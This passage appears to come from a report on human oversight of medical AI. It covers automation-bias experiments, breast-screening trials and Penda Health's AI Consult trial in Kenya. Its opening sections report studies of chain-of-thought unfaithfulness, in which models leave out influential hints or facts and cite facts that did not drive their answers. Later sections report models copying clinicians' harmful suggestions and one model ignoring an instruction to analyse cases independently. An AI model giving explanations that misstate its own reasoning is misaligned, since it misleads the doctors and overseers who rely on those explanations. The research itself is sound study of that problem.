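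Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)],

summed over the possible answers. This is zero if removing the fact changes nothing. With two possible answers and natural logarithms, a model that gave the first answer 90% of the time with the fact and 60% without it would score 0.31. They also measured how often the model's explanations cited each fact as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures, so a model scores close to 1 if it cites the influential facts often and the others rarely.

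GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With so few questions, the margins of error were too wide to rank the models, but none scored close to 1.

One question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. She was severely underweight, insisted that she was fat, and refused fluids and food. Her mental state on arrival (alert and oriented) had the most influence on Claude's choice of long-term treatment (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10), which had much less effect. A doctor who disagreed with the choice would probably have argued with Claude about facts that had little influence on it.

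### What the test misses

The planted-hint test looks for one influence the researchers already know about, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. A model that always acknowledges hints could still fail to mention a bias that the researchers didn't plant. Models also give unfaithful reasons when there is no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in their ordinary answers, such as arguing for "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

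The test can also be too harsh. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false, because any short account has to leave things out. They had three small models answer the same questions many times. With the professor hint, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in attached data, more attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. This is a fair objection to calling every such chain a fabrication, but an operator usually reads one explanation, and if it omits the deciding factor, they are misled even if the explanation is only incomplete.

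A stronger reply is that the hints were too easy. A model can take in "the answer is C" without any written reasoning, so it need not mention the hint. If it has to work out the hint in writing, its reasoning should be more informative. Dhoot and colleagues tested this with hints such as "(X + D) mod 4". Counting from A as 0, X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which stands for option C. For most models, the rate of following hints without mentioning them fell close to the level expected without a hint. GPT-5.5's figure dropped from 38 points to 5. The experiment could not show whether models ignored the harder hints because they failed to solve them or because they were less willing to use them after reasoning openly.

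METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard was lenient, since a model that worked through the clue's arithmetic but attributed the numbers to a dream would have passed. Under a stricter standard that required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

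On this evidence, a doctor has more reason to believe that a model's written steps are its real reasoning when it calculates a dose from weight, age and kidney function than when it explains a diagnosis it could have recognised immediately. But the doctor cannot easily tell which tasks are hard for a model. Dhoot and colleagues found that most models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did. Even when the written steps are the model's real reasoning, the weight used in the calculation may be wrong.

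### Explanations that let the operator check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether it helps a person verify the answer. Its main example is software that reports whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the software or solve the maze. If the software draws a path, the person can check the answer in seconds by following it, regardless of how the software found it. A complete list of a large model's numerical weights could be perfectly faithful but useless for checking its answer.

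Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation made the AI's answer easier to verify. In 24 it did not, usually because it only showed which factors had counted most. In 21 of those 24, including one on sepsis treatment, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did better, but so did people who were shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five cases where the explanation made the answer easier to verify, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and could see the published results as they did so, which makes the pattern less conclusive than it looks. But it fits the convoy experiment, in which participants could tell from "dense fog" which message to remember.

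An explanation often lets someone confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the path in the maze runs through a wall, the person knows that the path is wrong but not that the maze has no exit. Comparisons are even harder to verify. Fok and Weld expect that someone choosing the nearest of three exits would need to see the paths to all three, because seeing only one would help little. Likewise, a doctor choosing between antibiotics needs evidence on the alternatives as well as on the one the agent recommends.

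Some answers, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, cannot be verified when the decision is due. A judge can still check whether the defendant has the two earlier convictions that the software counted.

### Linking claims to dated records

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that answers a factual question and highlights the sentence it relied on in a trusted source, so the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. An agent that works from medical notes, court files or intelligence reports can do the same for each factual claim by linking to the relevant passage in the original record.

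The link needs a date, so that a doctor who opens the blood result behind a recommended dose can see whether it is from before the patient deteriorated. Knowing a report's age did not by itself help the convoy participants, so the display should also show whether a newer result exists. An officer approving a target also needs to know how old the intelligence is. A doctor reviewing an AI-written note needs the transcript of the conversation behind it.

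When an agent claims that something is absent, such as a patient's allergies, it should list the records it searched and the dates they cover, because a link to a single passage can't support the claim. The doctor can then see whether the agent missed any records, such as a file from another hospital.

Developers have begun to train medical models to cite evidence. *Clinical-R1* (2025) scores explanations partly on how often they cite findings from the patient's case, and *FaithMed* (2026) rewards reasoning steps that meet standards designed by clinicians. *FaithMed* uses "faithful" to mean that the evidence supports the reasoning. A doctor can use a citation to confirm a fact, but the citation does not show that the fact influenced the model. Afolabi and colleagues' models quoted the question exactly at every step, and removing what they quoted usually left the answer unchanged.

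Links also don't show what the agent left out. In the case of the 19-year-old, Claude could have linked every fact it cited perfectly and still left out her mental state. The agent could reduce this risk by also listing important findings that its explanation does not use, particularly those that count against its recommendation. Operators would not have time to read a long list, so the display should start with the claims that would change the decision if they were wrong, such as the allergy before the patient's family history.

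## Doctors given wrong AI advice

AI that reads medical images often comes with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced its answer. US regulators have called on developers to show a model's logic so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps helped hospital staff catch a model with a systematic error.

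### A biased model with heatmaps

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. Their diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time on two cases without AI.

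The clinicians saw six further cases with an AI's ratings for the three diseases. An ordinary model gave the ratings in three cases, and a model the researchers had trained to be biased gave them in the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The table gives the change from 73.0% in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

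| | AI ratings only | AI ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without heatmaps, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the ordinary model raised it. Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but this could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps may have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

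The heatmaps did contain a clue, because for patients over 80 they highlighted areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. But a heatmap shows only which areas the model used, not what it concluded from them. A clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that the model was using bone as a sign of age, and then discard its rating. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

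Even a clinician who worked all this out would have to make the diagnosis without help, because, unlike the path in Fok and Weld's maze, the heatmap gave no way to check the answer.

Explanations have helped little in other medical experiments too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a language model's suggestions. Biased suggestions removed much of that gain, and showing the doctors the model's chain of thought did not restore it.

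### Whether experience protects

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether senior doctors catch errors that juniors miss. They asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

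| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. As Sánchez points out, these figures do not measure how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in practice. No patient's care depended on the ratings, and real products are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

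Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), where an AI sometimes marked harmless blood vessels as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The numbers are small, but the task was also different. An expert can look at the marked vessel and see that it is harmless, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category does not point to anything specific to check.

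Checking for what an AI has failed to mark is even harder. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers reviewed 60 examinations. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had chosen examinations with an unusually high number of AI errors.

Doctors can also read a scan correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors rated breast scans and recommended what to do next. When the AI's estimate was wrong and the trainee's rating was correct, the trainee changed the recommendation to follow the AI 19.4% of the time, which a hospital checking only the ratings would have missed.

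Wrong advice can also mislead doctors when they think it comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally with either label. Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI may therefore address only part of the problem.

### Training and warnings

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the chatbot was ChatGPT-4o. The physicians worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult the chatbot. One group had access to its unaltered advice. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three of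 the cases.

Physicians who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them. The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, so it could not test whether the course reduced the harm from those errors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a traffic light, both based on the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

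Physicians could see from the traffic light which answers to doubt, whereas with a heatmap they have to work that out themselves. The same physicians saw both the light and the benchmark figure, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The trial may also overstate how well the method works. Other language models could probably recognise an error that a researcher had inserted into one chatbot's answer more easily than a mistake they all tended to make. For a shared mistake the light might be green, which would give the physician another reason to accept the wrong answer.

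### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. They can then compare the two, and should be less likely to use the AI's answer as their starting point. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of presenting AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight had to make a provisional diagnosis first. Both groups spent about three minutes on each image.

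On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's advice were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are small for so few participants, but they fit the other results. Judging first made the radiologists less open to the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. They agreed with the AI less often overall and changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing its advice, including about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. Across all findings, accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone scored 94%.

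Pathologists behaved similarly in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). Whether the AI was right or wrong, they were largely unwilling to give up their first judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put clear cases of automation bias among pathologists at about 7%. Time pressure did not make these cases more frequent but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

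*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a randomised experiment that found the opposite weakness. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them all that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

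Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% over the four blocks. In the last block, those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The unaided judgements of those who judged first had not become less accurate, so they were giving up correct answers for wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement had dropped faster than their trust in the AI. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and its picture on the screen in the last block, as an extra sign of malfunction. This makes it impossible to say exactly what caused that block's results, but it should have made the malfunction easier to notice.

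A doctor's first judgement can protect against wrong AI advice only if the doctor is willing to keep it. Fogliato's radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, hardly ever changed their answers. Schlicker's 48 "physicians", 18 of whom were final-year medical students, changed theirs too readily. The gap in experience may explain this difference, although experience made no difference within Schlicker's experiment. The claim of 96% accuracy may also have persuaded participants that they were wrong whenever they disagreed with the AI.

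Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Doctors on a ward would have even less chance of noticing, because they see one patient at a time. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A check of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients, should share responsibility for finding such failures.

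When an AI gives mostly good advice, it may matter little whether doctors consult it before or after answering on their own. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 US doctors worked on difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it first scored 85%, those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, and doctors using conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not significant, though doctors who consulted the AI first did 8.9 points better on final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about whether doctors could resist bad advice.

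Typing the doctor's judgement into a chatbot can also change the chatbot's advice. In that trial, the researchers told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 61 published cases, using eight models in 21 configurations. When the doctor's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less often. When the notes contained it, the models included it 20.4 points more often, partly by copying the notes.

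On average, the models also repeated 32.1% of the suggested next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced this share to 5.3%.

To prevent this copying, a hospital's software could store the doctor's answer and withhold it from the model until the model has also answered. The doctor would then see any real disagreement, and could still discuss the case with the model afterwards.

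### Letting the AI decide how many radiologists read a scan

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which software first gave each scan a risk score. Scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. About 90% went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

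Sánchez reports the full results, the last of which appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. Interval cancers are those doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a scan seemed clear.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
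| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

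The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to recognise a wrong rating to avoid harm. The radiologists in MASAI had less need to do this, because the score mainly determined how much attention a scan received. A scan scored too high got an extra reading, and one scored too low was still examined in full by a radiologist. That radiologist might have looked less carefully if the software had marked nothing, as the British readers seem to have done. If this had happened often, interval cancers should have increased, but there was no sign of an increase in the trial.

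MASAI had no group that received explanations, so it does not show that changing the workflow works better than explaining the AI. It also changed both the number of readers and what they saw on screen, so it cannot show which change led to the extra cancers being found. Decision support alone may account for some of the gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which a single radiologist read each scan, with or without AI support. The cancer detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without it.

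The two kinds of study also measured different things. MASAI counted results over all scans, and its software was usually right, whereas Jabbour and colleagues reported the cases with biased advice separately. Their clinicians gained 2.9 points with the ordinary model and lost 11.3 with the biased one. At those rates, they would have gained overall if the biased model had supplied fewer than about one in five of the predictions, since 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) is 0.20. A screening programme can therefore have good average results even if radiologists accept many of the AI's rare errors.

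That calculation assumes that people respond to an error the same way however rare errors are. But they may become less watchful after months of good advice, or learn where the AI tends to fail. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

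In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04, with a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.09). This arrangement prevents the AI from influencing the first reading and lets colleagues settle disagreements. It suits screening programmes, where every scan is checked for the same thing and several readers are already employed, but a doctor working alone in a clinic has no colleagues to settle a disagreement with the AI.

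## AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Clinicians at Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, often have no specialist to consult. Most are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of study and a one-year internship. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version of its AI Consult system that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and interrupts only when it finds a serious problem.

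### What the clinician sees

AI Consult runs inside the clinic's medical record software. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.

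*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a 17-month-old with diarrhoea whose clinician had prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole. The clinician received a red alert that nothing in the record showed an infection the drug would treat. The stool test was in the same record, so the clinician could check this in seconds. The clinician withdrew the prescription.

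A clinician can also acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. If they do change something, the model checks the notes again. The system can briefly hold up the clinician's work, but it only recommends treatments and never orders or cancels them itself.

### Why it does not wait to be asked

Penda's first version, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found from the system's logs that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Korom and colleagues put the highest uptake at about 60%. In interviews, some clinicians said they used the button mainly for complex or unclear cases, which left out the cases in which they were confident but wrong.

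In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button to ask for advice. In 62% of these visits, the clinician left the notes unchanged. The advice contained something harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of those (58%). By contrast, when a clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient, the advice led them to remove or reduce it only 22% of the time.

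Clinicians seemed to follow bad advice more readily than good advice, but at least part of the gap may come from clinicians sticking to their original plans. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to flag a mistake already in the notes, such as a wrong test or treatment. A clinician could follow that advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice usually required a change.

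### When to interrupt

An automatic check reaches confident clinicians, but it has to come early enough. Penda's designers first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The designers therefore ran the checks whenever the clinician left a field in the patient's record. This was still too late for clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have the medicine, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

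The advice also had to arrive quickly. The system slowed down when many clinicians began using it at once, so engineers reworked it until responses took less than three seconds on average. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, although reasoning models could handle some difficult medical questions better.

The designers also had to decide what should trigger a red alert. If too many alerts are unimportant, people stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda set its thresholds by writing definitions and examples of each colour into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, missing details of the patient's history also triggered one. Those alerts were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change how they took notes drastically to act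 on all of them, so Penda relaxed the threshold. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) also mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

Testing also exposed a fault in the pop-ups. Acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, so it triggered a check of whatever the clinician was still writing. The unfinished notes could then produce another red alert, and so on. Engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks.

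The first design had only red alerts. Penda added yellow ones for problems that were worth mentioning but did not justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw no alert waited in case one was still coming.

Clinicians don't have to read yellow alerts, which reduces interruptions but means they may miss something important. Njeri told Michigan Public that she had taken a four-month-old's fever and stuffy nose for a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

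### The 2025 study

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI funded the study and selected the 108 doctors who judged the results. The doctors read notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult.

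From March, after a month of adjustments, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. Based on calculations from the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that these very high error rates, along with an unusual way of measuring diagnostic error, may have inflated the reported benefit. The reviewing doctors also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors, but random disagreement would normally hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

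A more serious concern is that the doctors judged written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician might examine a child's chest either way but record the exam only when prompted. Better record-keeping less obviously explains the fall in inappropriate medicines, from 59% of visits to 52%, although a fuller note can make the same prescription look more justified.

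The system also checked the other clinicians' notes without showing them the results, so the researchers could compare how often each group's notes triggered alerts. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which a first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. In the other group it stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to put in a note to avoid a red alert from GPT-4o.

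Showing alerts made little difference at first. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The pop-ups did not yet appear reliably, and many clinicians did not know how important they were. Penda fixed the technical problems, coached clinicians, and told each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. The repairs and the coaching overlapped, so the study cannot separate their effects.

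An acknowledgement shows only that someone dismissed the alert, since a busy clinician can click without reading. Recording acknowledgements can still help investigators after something goes wrong. Early in the study, an infant with low oxygen died after the system had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The software did not yet record acknowledgements, so investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

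Ranking clinicians by their rate of unresolved alerts treats those who ignored an alert the same as those who had a good reason to reject it. One clinician complained that the system flagged injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything. A clinician worried about their ranking might follow an alert like that against their own judgment.

The colours did reflect the quality of care to some extent. The table shows how often the reviewing doctors found an error for each colour of the last check, including visits in which clinicians never saw the colour.

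| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For tests, the colour did not indicate the risk of error. For treatment it did, but the doctors still found errors in a third of the visits that ended in green. A clinician who takes the tick as approval could stop looking for mistakes, as the British breast-screening readers seem to have done when software marked nothing.

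### The randomised trial

Better notes and plans matter mainly if patients do better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, June 2026) reports a trial that tested whether AI Consult improves patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Each patient went into their clinician's group, which makes this a cluster-randomised trial. If the researchers had randomised individual patients instead, a clinician who had learned something from the tool could not have set it aside when treating a patient in the group without it.

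Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases met this definition without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is not a statistically significant difference.

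The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. This can happen when patients are spread unevenly between clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other. If a clinic like that has more failures for reasons unrelated to the tool, it makes the tool look worse until the analysis accounts for it. The 23% decrease in treatment failures reported by Michigan Public refers to the adjusted odds. The actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

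The physicians also reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the trial found no clear difference in several decisions, including whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly and whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, which more than covered the model's 4-cent cost.

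### Why patients may not do measurably better

Treatment failure was rare, which left little room for improvement. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

A large improvement in treatment decisions can produce a small improvement in patient outcomes. The 2025 figures imply that AI Consult prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one such error in 50 led to treatment failure within two weeks, a rate invented for this example, the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients, out of about 20.

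Many patients also recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The child with diarrhoea would probably have recovered with or without metronidazole. Other mistakes, such as missing high blood pressure, may do no visible harm for years.

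Some outcome measures can make worse decisions look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinician who rightly refuses antibiotics may therefore see more patients go elsewhere.

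The trial may also have understated the tool's effect because clinicians in the two groups shared clinics and could learn from each other. Or the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. The researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. They attributed no serious harm to the tool, but the 14 deaths or hospitalisations with it and 17 without it are too few to rule out rare harm.

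### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The trial's physicians examined 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, followed part of it in 57.3% and rejected it in 23.2%. The physicians rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases, as neutral in 4.0%, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%.

Clinicians rejected 232 of the 1,000 alerts, but physicians judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate in only 42. Even if clinicians rejected all 42, the other 190 rejections (82%) were of advice that the physicians did not consider unsafe or inappropriate. Overrides help only when more than half of them are right, and these appear to fall far short of that.

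But safe advice can still be unnecessary, in which case rejecting it does no harm. Njeri told Michigan Public that about half of the recommendations helped her and that the rest were seldom wrong. In the 2025 study, reviewing doctors found no significant diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis. Even a system that rarely gives dangerous advice can cause alert fatigue if it often interrupts unnecessarily.

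The physicians judged 716 of the clinicians' responses to the alerts (71.6%) to be unjustified. Clinicians rejected only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Many had probably left out a part that the physicians thought important. The physicians had only the written record, whereas the clinicians had met the patients and might have had reasons they didn't write down.

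Clinical officers in the trial remained fully responsible for their decisions. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so no regulator had to approve the thresholds. Penda chose them and wrote the model's instructions. During the 2025 rollout, it also ranked clinicians by how many red alerts they left unresolved. Penda therefore had considerable influence over decisions for which clinicians were responsible.

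## AI that interviews patients or prescribes

Penda's clinicians saw every patient themselves, and AI Consult only checked their notes. Other systems interview patients or prescribe drugs. The doctors overseeing these systems may watch every conversation, approve the agent's advice afterwards, or review only a sample of its decisions. Lighter oversight saves them more time but gives them fewer chances to catch a mistake before it reaches a patient.

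### A doctor watching every chat

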